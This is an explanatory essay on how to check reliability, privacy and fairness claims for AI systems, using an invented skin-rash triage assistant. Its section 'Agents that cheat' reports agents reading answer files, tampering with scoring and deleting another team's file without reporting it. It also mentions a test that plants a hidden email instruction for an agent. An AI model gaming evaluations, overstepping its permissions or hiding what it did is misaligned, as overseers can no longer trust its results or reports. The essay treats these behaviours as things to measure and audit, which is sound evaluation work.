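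Part of the lag may come from how the score is calculated. The dashboard's least accurate agent solves only 16.7% of tasks, but its overall reliability is 0.69, against 0.85 for the most accurate. Regular failure counts as consistency, which raises the weak agent's score. Its outcome consistency is 0.80, higher than that of ten of the other 14 agents. Robustness scores are also near their maximum, so they can't rise much. Because accuracy and reliability are scaled so differently, comparing their growth shows less than it seems to. The findings on discrimination and rewording are stronger because they don't depend on the average.

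The study has other limits, most of which the authors acknowledge. Its two benchmarks cover only a small part of what people ask agents to do. Each benchmark used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold might have changed the results. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. GPT-4o, which graded the breaches, also makes mistakes.

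Newer models may also behave differently. In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed 15 agents, the newest of which used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It had no results for GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

### How bad the failures are

GPT-4o graded breaches by severity, and the grades were given weights of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Risk was the frequency of breaches multiplied by their average weight. Recent models broke fewer rules, and most breaches were not severe. The most common breaches were wrong charges and refunds.

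These weights are a matter of judgement, and they would be a poor fit for the invented clinic. If the clinic graded a needless urgent appointment as low severity and a missed infection as high, four needless appointments would count as much as one missed infection. Few doctors would accept that ratio. The certificate avoids the problem by setting a separate limit for dangerous misses.

User complaints can help an assessor grade failures and find scenarios nobody had thought of. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of them severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and another 17.1% significant. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many uses went well, so an assessor cannot calculate a failure rate from them.

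### How many clean trials are enough

None of the scores so far could show that dangerous misses are rarer than 1 in 1,000. The assessor needs many urgent cases to show that, and a rule for deciding when there are enough.

The simplest rule allows no failures at all. Suppose the assistant's true miss rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. The probability that it handles one urgent case correctly is 0.999, and the probability that it handles *n* independent cases correctly is 0.999ⁿ. The assessor wants *n* to be large enough that an assistant this bad would get through at most 5% of the time:

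0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

After 2,995 urgent cases without a miss, the assessor can state with 95% confidence that the assistant's miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. This means that an assistant with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would pass the test no more than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that this particular assistant has a 95% chance of being good enough. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the miss rate that a run without misses rules out.

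The zero-failure test catches bad systems quickly, but it can also fail good ones. An assistant that missed 1 urgent rash in 20 would have a 95% chance of missing at least one in the first 59 cases. One that missed 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the certificate requires, would still have a 26% chance of at least one miss in 2,995 cases. Testing 20 scenarios would take 59,900 urgent cases, more than the 50,000 patient records the provider trained on, and the better assistant would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of passing them all. Testing each skin-tone group separately would take even more cases.

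The assessor can allow for an unlucky miss by planning a longer test, such as about 4,750 cases with at most one miss. This has to be decided before testing starts, because running 2,995 cases, seeing a miss and then continuing until the results look acceptable would give a bad assistant extra chances to pass.

The cases also have to be independent. Three thousand photos of the same 100 rashes may provide little more evidence than one photo of each, because an assistant that misreads one photo of a rash will probably misread the others. For the same reason, five runs of one task cannot replace five different tasks.

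Even a perfect result holds only for the mix of situations the assessor sampled. Suppose only 30 of the 2,995 photos were blurred. Even if the assistant missed nothing in those 30, its miss rate on blurred photos could still be almost 10%. If patients later sent mostly blurred photos, its overall miss rate could be many times the 1-in-1,000 limit, even though the model hadn't changed. Setting the limit separately for each scenario guards against this, but only for the scenarios the assessor listed.

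Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet apply this definition to general AI agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which requests the agents will receive or what the operating conditions are. The rash assistant has a much narrower task, so the zero-failure test suits it better than it would suit an agent that works across the whole web.

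### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

Epic, a US medical records software company, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported a discrimination (the probability that a patient with sepsis got a higher score than a patient without it) of between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found a discrimination of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). At the alarm setting they examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised an alarm for 18% of all patients.

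The change of hospital may not explain the whole drop. Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria, so the two figures partly measure different things. The lower figure still matters to a hospital, which needs the model to find patients who are actually ill.

Epic has since replaced the model. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in October 2022 that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Kamran and colleagues later found another weakness in the original model, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). When they excluded scores produced after doctors had begun treatment, the model did about as well as chance. The 2021 figures describe the old product. Local training should help with differences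 between hospitals, but it also means that each hospital may run a slightly different model, so one hospital's test results may not apply to another.

### Agents that cheat

Test results can also mislead when a system finds a way to pass without doing the work. When the Princeton researchers checked their own set-up for the GAIA benchmark, they found that a folder open to the agent held a file with the correct answer, and that in many cases agents went straight to websites that hosted copies of the answers. The researchers blocked both routes for the final version of the study.

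The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

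| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The table shows nine of the 20 models that Gray Swan tested. The order near the top is uncertain, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and the bottom is too large to be due to chance. Models from the same company also differ widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, so a buyer should look up the exact version. As Faisal notes, Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

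A cheating rate includes only detected cheating. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to search the records of its own tests for cheating, and treats its totals as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. An assessor should therefore read some of the records as well as the scores. If the rash assistant only scores photos, it cannot tamper with its own test. But if the clinic also let an agent manage the appointment queue, the agent could clear a backlog by marking every request as routine, and this would count as a success on a measure of waiting times.

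### Would better models make the tests redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that current models are too far from perfect on realistic tasks to support the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can state full confidence every time without misleading anyone, but they add that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two imperfect models can be equally accurate and still fail in quite different ways.

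The point about harder benchmarks is weak for a fixed task such as reading rashes, which doesn't get harder as models improve. A future assistant might make almost no mistakes on it, but somebody would still have to show this, and that takes more trials as failures become rarer. Demonstrating a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a miss, and demonstrating one below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. Small tests become less informative as models improve, because a good model and an excellent one will both pass them.

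The objection is partly right about the trend. Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size in the study, so some current failures may disappear without special effort, but consistency often got worse. Failures may also become more harmful as they become rarer. The Decoder reports that AISI warned cheating could have worse consequences even if its rate stays constant, since more capable models could find more harmful methods that are harder to detect.

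People also tend to supervise a system less as it improves. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful when a person checks its work but unacceptable when nobody does. Suppose a nurse at the invented clinic reviewed every routine recommendation for a year and found very few errors, so the clinic dropped the review. The assistant would be as accurate as before, but its errors would now reach patients.

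## Checking a privacy commitment

A patient whose photo reaches a stranger will probably never know, whereas one who wrongly gets a routine appointment may well find out when the rash gets worse. An assessor therefore can't check the invented provider's privacy commitment by running thousands of cases and counting failures. The commitment also has several parts, which need different evidence.

| Part of the promise | Evidence an assessor can look for |
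|---|---|
| What the trained model reveals about people in its training data | A mathematical proof about the training method, and attacks on the finished model |
| What the provider keeps, and for how long | Deletion logs, and a search of storage and backups |
| Who can read it | Access rules, and records of who opened what |
| What the provider reuses for training | A full list of the training data, and a search of it for planted records |
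| What a court could make the provider keep or hand over | The law where the provider operates, and how much data it holds |
| What an AI agent may do with connected accounts | Permissions, activity logs, and trials with decoy files |

The invented certificate's limit of 1 on epsilon and its 30-day deletion rule cover only the first two rows. A provider could meet both requirements and still let any employee browse this month's photos.

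### Limiting what training reveals

Deleting a photo does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Language models can repeat passages of their training data word for word, sometimes including personal details. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) note this problem in *VaultGemma*, a report on a Google model built to avoid it.

Differential privacy limits the problem mathematically. Imagine training the rash model with one patient's record and then again without it. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could lead to many different models. The training method is differentially private if no result is much more likely with the record than without it. In symbols, let *M* be the training method, *D* and *D′* two datasets that differ in one record, and *S* any set of possible models:

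P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

This must hold for every such pair of datasets, in both directions. Epsilon (ε) sets how far the two probabilities can differ, and delta (δ) is a small extra allowance. If both were zero, no record could affect the model, so it would learn nothing.

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters after each batch of examples, and engineers call the list of adjustments a gradient. DP-SGD changes the procedure as follows:

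1. The algorithm picks a batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of being in it.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length. If the model had two parameters and the maximum was 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, would shrink to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) would stay as it was.
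4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the total, divides by the batch size and updates the parameters.
5. Accounting software tracks how much all the steps together could reveal, and the developer stops before the total passes the chosen epsilon.

Training clips each record's gradient before adding noise because noise can hide only a contribution of limited size. An unusual record, such as a photo of a very rare rash, tends to produce a large gradient that would stand out without clipping.

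Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, in 100,000 such steps. Each batch held about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The noise added to each parameter's total was typically only about 0.6 times the most that one sequence could contribute, which would hide a sequence poorly from an attacker who knew it was in the batch. Much of the protection comes from the random sampling. The dataset had 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so a given sequence had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any one batch.

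### What epsilon means

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the provider trained the rash model on a certain patient's record, which would reveal that the patient had sought help for a rash. The attacker starts at even odds. If delta is zero, nothing the attacker learns from the model can multiply those odds by more than e^ε. At an epsilon of 1, the odds can rise from 1 to 1 to 2.718 to 1, a probability of 2.718 / 3.718, or 73%. At an epsilon of 8, they can rise to 2,981 to 1, or 99.97%.

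| Epsilon | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

These ceilings hold even against an attacker who knows every other record and has unlimited computing power. Real attackers will usually be less successful, so a model with an epsilon of 8 may be hard to attack in practice, even though the guarantee itself is very weak.

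The invented certificate limits epsilon but not delta. A method that just published one patient's record, chosen at random from the 50,000, would satisfy an epsilon of 0 with a delta of 1 in 50,000. The certificate should require a delta far smaller than that.

The commitment should also state whether the limit applies to a record or to a patient. If a patient has five records from five visits, an epsilon of 1 per record allows up to 5 for that patient, and the ceiling rises from 73% to 99.3%. VaultGemma's epsilon of at most 2 applies to a single sequence. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each copy separately. For text that appeared seven times, multiplying gives an epsilon of 14, which is too high to be a useful limit.

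Updates also add to the privacy loss. If the provider trains versions 1.0 and 1.1 on the same patients' data, each with an epsilon of 1, the combined epsilon for an attacker who studies both can be as high as 2. Certifying each version separately would miss this.

### What the proof leaves out

A proof covers only the training process it describes. Many developers fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Some apply differential privacy only to that stage. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can create "a false sense of security", because the original model may already have memorised personal information. If the rash assistant's provider had started from an image model trained on photos from the web, epsilon would apply to the 50,000 patients but not to the people in those photos.

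Epsilon doesn't cover the photos that patients send once the assistant is in use. It also doesn't stop the model from learning general facts. If a certain pattern of spots usually means a certain infection, the model can infer that infection from a new patient's photo. Differential privacy permits this because the model would have learned the pattern without any one patient's data.

The code may also fail to match the proof. A programmer could mistakenly clip the batch's average gradient instead of each record's gradient. The model would train normally and the provider would report an epsilon of 1, but the guarantee would be false.

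### Attacking the model to test the claim

A membership inference attack tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on, so the simplest attack measures the model's error on a record and guesses that the record was used in training if the error is unusually small. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes these attacks as the basic tool of privacy auditing, which checks whether software meets its theoretical guarantee.

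An auditor can use an attack's results to calculate a minimum value for epsilon. If delta is zero, an attack can flag used records at most e^ε times as often as unused ones. Suppose an attack on the rash model flags 30% of used records and 5% of unused ones. Then e^ε is at least 6, so epsilon is at least ln 6, or about 1.8. With enough records to rule out luck, this would show that the provider's claim of 1 is wrong.

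Now suppose the attack flags 6% of used records and 5% of unused ones. Epsilon is then at least ln 1.2, or about 0.18, but the true value could still be 8. A better attack, or the same attack on different records, might show this. For example, the model could protect almost all patients with common rashes but expose ten with rare ones, and an average over thousands of records would hardly change. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence for a privacy claim, although a successful one can disprove it.

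Auditors used to measure leakage by training a model many times, with and without a chosen record, which takes far too much computation for a large language model. Newer methods need only one training run. The auditor makes up records called canaries, for example 1,000 of them, and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor attacks the model and guesses which ones went in. If epsilon is 1 and delta is zero, as claimed, the auditor should get no more than about 731 right on average. A score of 800 would be almost impossible at that privacy level, so it would refute the claim. The auditor could easily get 520 right by guessing, so that score could mean either a private model or a weak attack.

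The results depend on what the canaries look like. Very odd ones leave the strongest traces, so they come closest to measuring the worst case. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), which studies fine-tuned language models, points out that realistic ones may do more to reassure users that data like theirs is safe. Auditors can also plant several copies of one canary to see how well the model protects a secret that a small group shares. The paper introduces an automated way to make effective canaries by having a model write text at high temperature. It also adds a method for measuring what leaks through synthetic data, meaning artificial records that a fine-tuned model writes.

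For the rash assistant, the canaries would be invented patients with photos and labels. The assessor would have to add them to the training data before training starts and keep the list secret, since a provider that knew which records were fake could remove them.

### The cost in quality

When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest language model with publicly available parameters trained with differential privacy from the start. Its developers compared it with Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without this protection, and with OpenAI's much older GPT-2.

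| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | Not reported |

Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma to be about as capable as unprotected models from five years earlier. Privacy may not account for the whole gap, since VaultGemma used the design and training recipe of the older Gemma 2. The biggest loss was on general knowledge. This makes sense if many facts appear in only a few documents, because the method limits how much the model can learn from any one sequence.

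The team also tested for memorisation by prompting the models with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether they produced the next 50. VaultGemma never did, exactly or nearly, while every earlier Gemma model sometimes did. A failed attack alone is weak evidence of privacy, but this result is consistent with the proof of VaultGemma's privacy guarantee.

The hypothetical provider has a harder task, with an epsilon of 1 and only 50,000 records. At the same noise setting, the average gradient contains about 1,000 times as much noise for a batch of 500 records as for a batch of 518,000. A model trained this way might well miss more infections, and the extra errors may affect small groups of patients more.

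### Policies, contracts and a court order

Differential privacy cannot show that the provider deleted a photo or kept its staff from looking at it. For those parts of the promise, patients have to depend on something else, usually a privacy policy that the provider writes and can change. A contract is stronger because it can set penalties for a breach, but someone has to discover the breach first, and patients cannot negotiate the terms.

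Courts can override a company's privacy commitment. The New York Times and other news publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted its chat logs as evidence. On 13 May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to "jettison its commitment" to let users control their data (OpenAI, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, 2025).

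OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. It began preserving them in mid-May but did not tell users until 5 June, about three weeks later, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. The duty to retain new data ended on 26 September 2025. In an October update to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company said it would still store some user data from April to September because the newspaper continued to demand it. It said that only a small legal and security team could see the data and that it had not handed the data over.

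OpenAI's terms allow it to keep data when the law requires, so the company could obey the order without breaking its written policy. The invented certificate has no such exception, so a similar order would make its deletion promise false on day 31. The certificate should state the exception and require the provider to warn the clinic promptly of any such order, unless a court forbids the warning.

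The order covered the free version of ChatGPT and the Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions. It also didn't affect business customers with "zero data retention" agreements because, OpenAI explained, the company never stored their data. The rash assistant's provider could likewise score each photo and discard it at once, or run the model on the patient's phone. The clinic would then have no photo to look at if a patient later disputed the recommendation. If the photo passed through the provider's servers, the clinic would also have to take the provider's word that it wasn't stored.

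### Outside audits and verifiable hardware

An outside auditor can test whether the provider keeps its promises. To check the deletion promise, the auditor could submit decoy photos, wait 30 days and then search the provider's storage and backups for them. To check the promise about reuse, the auditor could search the training data for the same photos. This is much better evidence than a policy. But an audit covers only a certain period and the systems the auditor can see, and the provider often pays for it and helps set its scope. The search would miss a copy on a server that nobody mentioned. The auditor may also need access to sensitive data, which creates another privacy risk.

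Hardware can provide evidence for every request, not just during an audit. One example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. When a server starts, a security chip computes a digital fingerprint of its software and signs it with a secret key. Apple lists the fingerprints of its approved software in a public log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. The phone checks the signature and the log before it sends any data, and it encrypts the data so that only an approved server can read it. If Apple wanted to start keeping users' requests, it would have to publish the software that did so, or defeat the protections in its own security chips.

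The fingerprint proves which software is running, but not that it is safe. Somebody has to inspect the code, and they may overlook a flaw. An attacker with physical access to a server might extract the secret key and use it to falsely certify different software. Apple also designs the chips, so users still depend on Apple to some degree. For the rash assistant, such hardware could protect a photo while the model scores it, but it wouldn't protect the copy that a nurse saves to the patient's file.

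### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

In 2026 a group of biologists had reason to ask whether an AI provider had kept its promises, but had almost no way to check. On 23 September Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its Claude agents had found an unfamiliar system in viral DNA. About 950 agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours. The system's repeating layout resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the newly found system does.

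Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognised it. He and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes, which they called "jumbotrons", for four years without publishing their findings. They had also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which summarises what Mestre told The New York Times. He worried that Anthropic had used their information to train later models. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026) carries his interview with the Anadolu news agency, in which he said that the overlap extended to the same genes in the same viruses. He added that Claude could use extensions to reach parts of his research environment, including project files on Google Drive and messages on Slack.

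Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

Sabah's headline calls the discovery "stolen", but Mestre told Anadolu that he could not say whether Claude had drawn on his unpublished work. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking it, and thought it more plausible that people and existing knowledge had guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

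The overlap is weak evidence of a leak, because two competent searches of the viruses should find the same genes. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had already identified the main enzyme, though it believed Claude was the first to notice the repeats and a partner protein. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer who was not involved, told The New York Times that many in the field knew about these systems. A company's denial is not strong evidence either when only the company can check it. Anthropic says in its announcement that a single team does everything from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments, so the rule that keeps this team from seeing users' conversations matters a great deal.

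Mestre could have checked very little himself. He could have looked up his account's training settings and the permissions he had given each extension, but these would not have shown whether Anthropic respected his choices. His chat history could have shown that he shared the findings before the announcement, but nobody seems to dispute that.

Mestre could also have tried an attack himself. "Jumbotrons" was a private nickname, so it worked a little like an accidental canary. If a model from before the news coverage had produced the name in a fresh account, with no extensions and no web search, that would have suggested that his text had reached the training data. It would not have been conclusive, because the enzymes come from "jumbo" viruses and a model might invent a similar pun. A random twelve-digit number in each draft would have been a better canary, since the chance of guessing it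 is one in a trillion. But if the model had failed to produce the number, he would have learned almost nothing, because a model can learn a finding from a document without being able to repeat a number in it.

Anthropic holds much better evidence and could show it to an independent auditor:

- The dates of the model's training data. If they ended before Mestre's team first shared the findings, the model could not have learned them from the team's chats.
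- The training data itself, which the auditor could search for "jumbotrons" and for sentences from the drafts.
- Records of who at Anthropic opened user data.
- Logs of the 21-hour search, which would show whether any agent opened anything besides the DNA database and its tools.

The auditor would also have to ask what Anthropic means by a "transcript". The word might not cover a Google Drive file that Claude opened during a chat.

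Assessors should test connected accounts separately, because the person who connects one often exposes other people's data too. Mestre's colleagues wrote some of the Slack messages that Claude could reach, and they may never have agreed to that. If the invented clinic let an agent manage appointments through its email, an assessor could put a decoy medical file in the mailbox, give the agent a task that didn't require the file, and check the log to see whether the agent opened it. The assessor could also email the clinic a hidden instruction to forward the file, then check whether the agent obeyed.

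In the Anadolu interview, Mestre asked for several of the same safeguards: clear retention rules, explicit consent instead of vague default settings, a firm separation between the data a model handles in use and the data it trains on, and a way to audit which connected services an agent can reach. Martínez Ron (2026) reports in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* that Mestre has decided to stop using Claude and recommends that others look for alternatives. Another provider's promise will be just as hard for him to check unless the alternative runs on his own computer or comes with evidence of this kind.

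## Testing resistance to biased training data

The provider of the invented rash assistant could keep every privacy promise and still train the model on data that misrepresents some patients. The invented certificate limits the harm by capping the error gap, the difference in error rate between patients with light and dark skin, at 2 percentage points. Before measuring the gap, the assessor has to work out what could be wrong with the data, because a test that exposes one flaw may miss another.

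### What can be wrong with the data

Some groups may be missing from the training data or rare in it. Only 5,000 of the invented provider's 50,000 records come from patients with dark skin, so the model has had less chance to learn what urgent rashes look like on them.

Labels can be wrong, or they can accurately record something other than what the system is meant to learn. A tired doctor who marks an urgent infection as routine produces a wrong label. Suppose the provider instead labelled a rash "urgent" whenever the patient ended up in an emergency department. Each label would correctly record a visit, but the labels would understate the needs of patients who live far from a hospital. Researchers call the emergency visit here a proxy, because it stands in for urgency.

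Bias is harder to spot when the data accurately record past unfairness. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) describes a company that trains a model on its employees' salaries to decide what to pay new ones. If the company has underpaid women, the model will learn to do the same, even though every figure matches the payroll. Someone has to judge what the women should have earned, because rechecking the records would not reveal it.

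Wrong labels may do more damage than missing groups, a common starting point for discussions of biased data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used seven datasets, including one of skin conditions with 86% of its images from people with light skin. They deliberately damaged the training data by removing some or all of the disadvantaged group's records, or by changing a share of that group's positive labels to negative, and left the test data unchanged. The wrong labels did more harm than the missing records, especially when other details in the data revealed a person's group, as a first name can reveal gender. Biases injected by a program are neater than real ones, but the result suggests that the invented provider should check its doctors' labels before looking for more photos.

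### When cost stood in for need

A well-known case of a biased label comes from US health care, where hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that predicted each patient's future health costs and used them as a measure of need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients because access to care was unequal, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores.

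At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. They made up 17.7% of the patients selected for extra help, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise this to 46.5%. They also developed a corrected algorithm that was both fairer and more accurate. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that Obermeyer and colleagues warned the findings might not apply elsewhere.

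### A test set with the same flaw

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the cost-based algorithm would have passed a conventional evaluation, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing its scores with patients' actual health.

The invented assistant could have a similar hidden problem. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photos of dark skin, 100 of them show urgent rashes, and the doctors marked 30 of those 100 as routine. A model that had learned the doctors' habit would match every label and score 100%, but miss 30 urgent rashes. A model that classified every photo correctly would score 97%, because the test would count 30 of its correct answers as false alarms. A provider that chose between them by score would release the worse model.

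The assessor therefore needs test labels from a source that doesn't share the flaw, such as laboratory results or in-person examinations by dermatologists who haven't seen the original label. Patient records from the following weeks could also help, but they would leave out patients who couldn't get another appointment.

### How many people it takes to measure the gap

If the labels are sound, the assessor can calculate the error rate for each of two groups and subtract one from the other. For more than two groups, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) uses the largest difference between any two.

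The calculation is easy, but luck affects the result. If the true error rate is *p* in both groups and the assessor tests *n* people from each, the 95% margin of error on the gap is:

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The 2 is there because both groups' rates are uncertain. With a 5% error rate and a margin of 1 percentage point, this gives:

*n* = 1.96² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 3,650

The assessor needs about 3,650 people from each group, or 7,300 in all. If a tenth of the assistant's users have dark skin, a random sample would need about 36,500 people to include 3,650 of them. A random sample of about 20,300 would be enough to measure the gap between the groups' error rates with a 1-point margin, because the error rate for the large light-skinned group would be very precise. Recruiting equal numbers from both groups still requires far fewer people.

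With a 1-point margin of error, a measured gap of 1.5 points could be a true gap of 2.5. To show convincingly that the assistant meets the certificate's 2-point cap, its measured gap would have to be below about 1 point. Halving the margin would take four times as many people. Small subgroups are even harder to test. If patients over 70 with dark skin were 1% of users, finding 3,650 of them by random sampling would take about 365,000 people.

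### Why fairness measures conflict

Two groups can be treated unequally even when the error gap between them is zero, because the gap counts missed infections and needless appointments alike. The errors in one group could all be missed infections, while those in the other are all needless appointments. An assessor might therefore want to compare several kinds of error, but it is often impossible to equalise them all.

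Suppose a test for some condition is used in two groups. In both, 80% of its positive results are correct, and it misses 20% of true cases. Half of the first group has the condition, but only a fifth of the second does.

| Per 1,000 people | Group where half have the condition | Group where a fifth have it |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 500 | 200 |
| Cases found | 400 | 160 |
| Positive calls | 500 | 200 |
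| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| People without the condition | 500 | 800 |
| False alarms as a share of people without it | 20% | 5% |

A positive result is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and a sick person is equally likely to be detected. But a healthy person in the first group is four times as likely to get a false positive. The overall error rates are 20% and 8%, so the test would also fail a limit of 2 percentage points on the difference between them.

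Better tuning cannot remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group with the condition, *v* the share of positive calls that are right, and *m* the share of true cases missed. Counting people as in the table gives:

false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false alarm rates must differ too. Chouldechova set out this relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem about risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). The conflict disappears if the condition is equally common in both groups or if the predictions are perfect.

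People also disagree about whether a difference in *p* is real. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) discusses data on COMPAS, a tool US courts have used to predict reoffending. In those data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants. If the figures reflect how often people reoffend, forcing the predicted rates to match would misjudge some defendants. But arrests also depend on where police look for crime, so rearrest may be a biased label. The formula works with either interpretation and cannot show which is right.

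The invented clinic has to choose which errors to equalise, and the harm they cause is a sensible guide. A missed infection is usually worse than a needless appointment, so equal miss rates probably matter more to its patients than equal false alarm rates.

### Proving that bias could not change a prediction

Error rates describe the model that the provider trained, but data-bias robustness also depends on the models the provider would have trained if the data had been different. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) shows how to prove data-bias robustness for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions.

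The assessor first specifies which biases are plausible. The method allows for missing records, wrong labels and fake records, each up to a chosen number. The assessor can combine these and restrict them to one group. For the rash assistant, the assessor might specify that up to 50 cases on dark skin labelled "routine" should have been labelled "urgent".

Retraining the model on every possible version of the data would take far too long, because there are more than 10¹²⁰ ways to choose 50 records from 5,000. The program instead runs the training procedure once, using ranges in place of exact numbers.

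The paper illustrates this with a tree that decides whom to hire, trained on nine past applicants. The tree splits applicants by whether their test score is above 3. Employers accepted four of the five applicants above that score, a proportion of 0.8, so the tree accepts anyone in that range. Suppose that one Black applicant may have been wrongly rejected. The only rejected applicant above 3 was Black, so without the bias the proportion could be from 0.8 to 1. The whole range is above one half, which proves that the tree would accept a new applicant with a score of 7 whether or not the rejection was fair. If any two labels could be wrong, the range would run from 0.4 to 1 and the proof would fail. The program also has to check whether different labels would have led to a different split.

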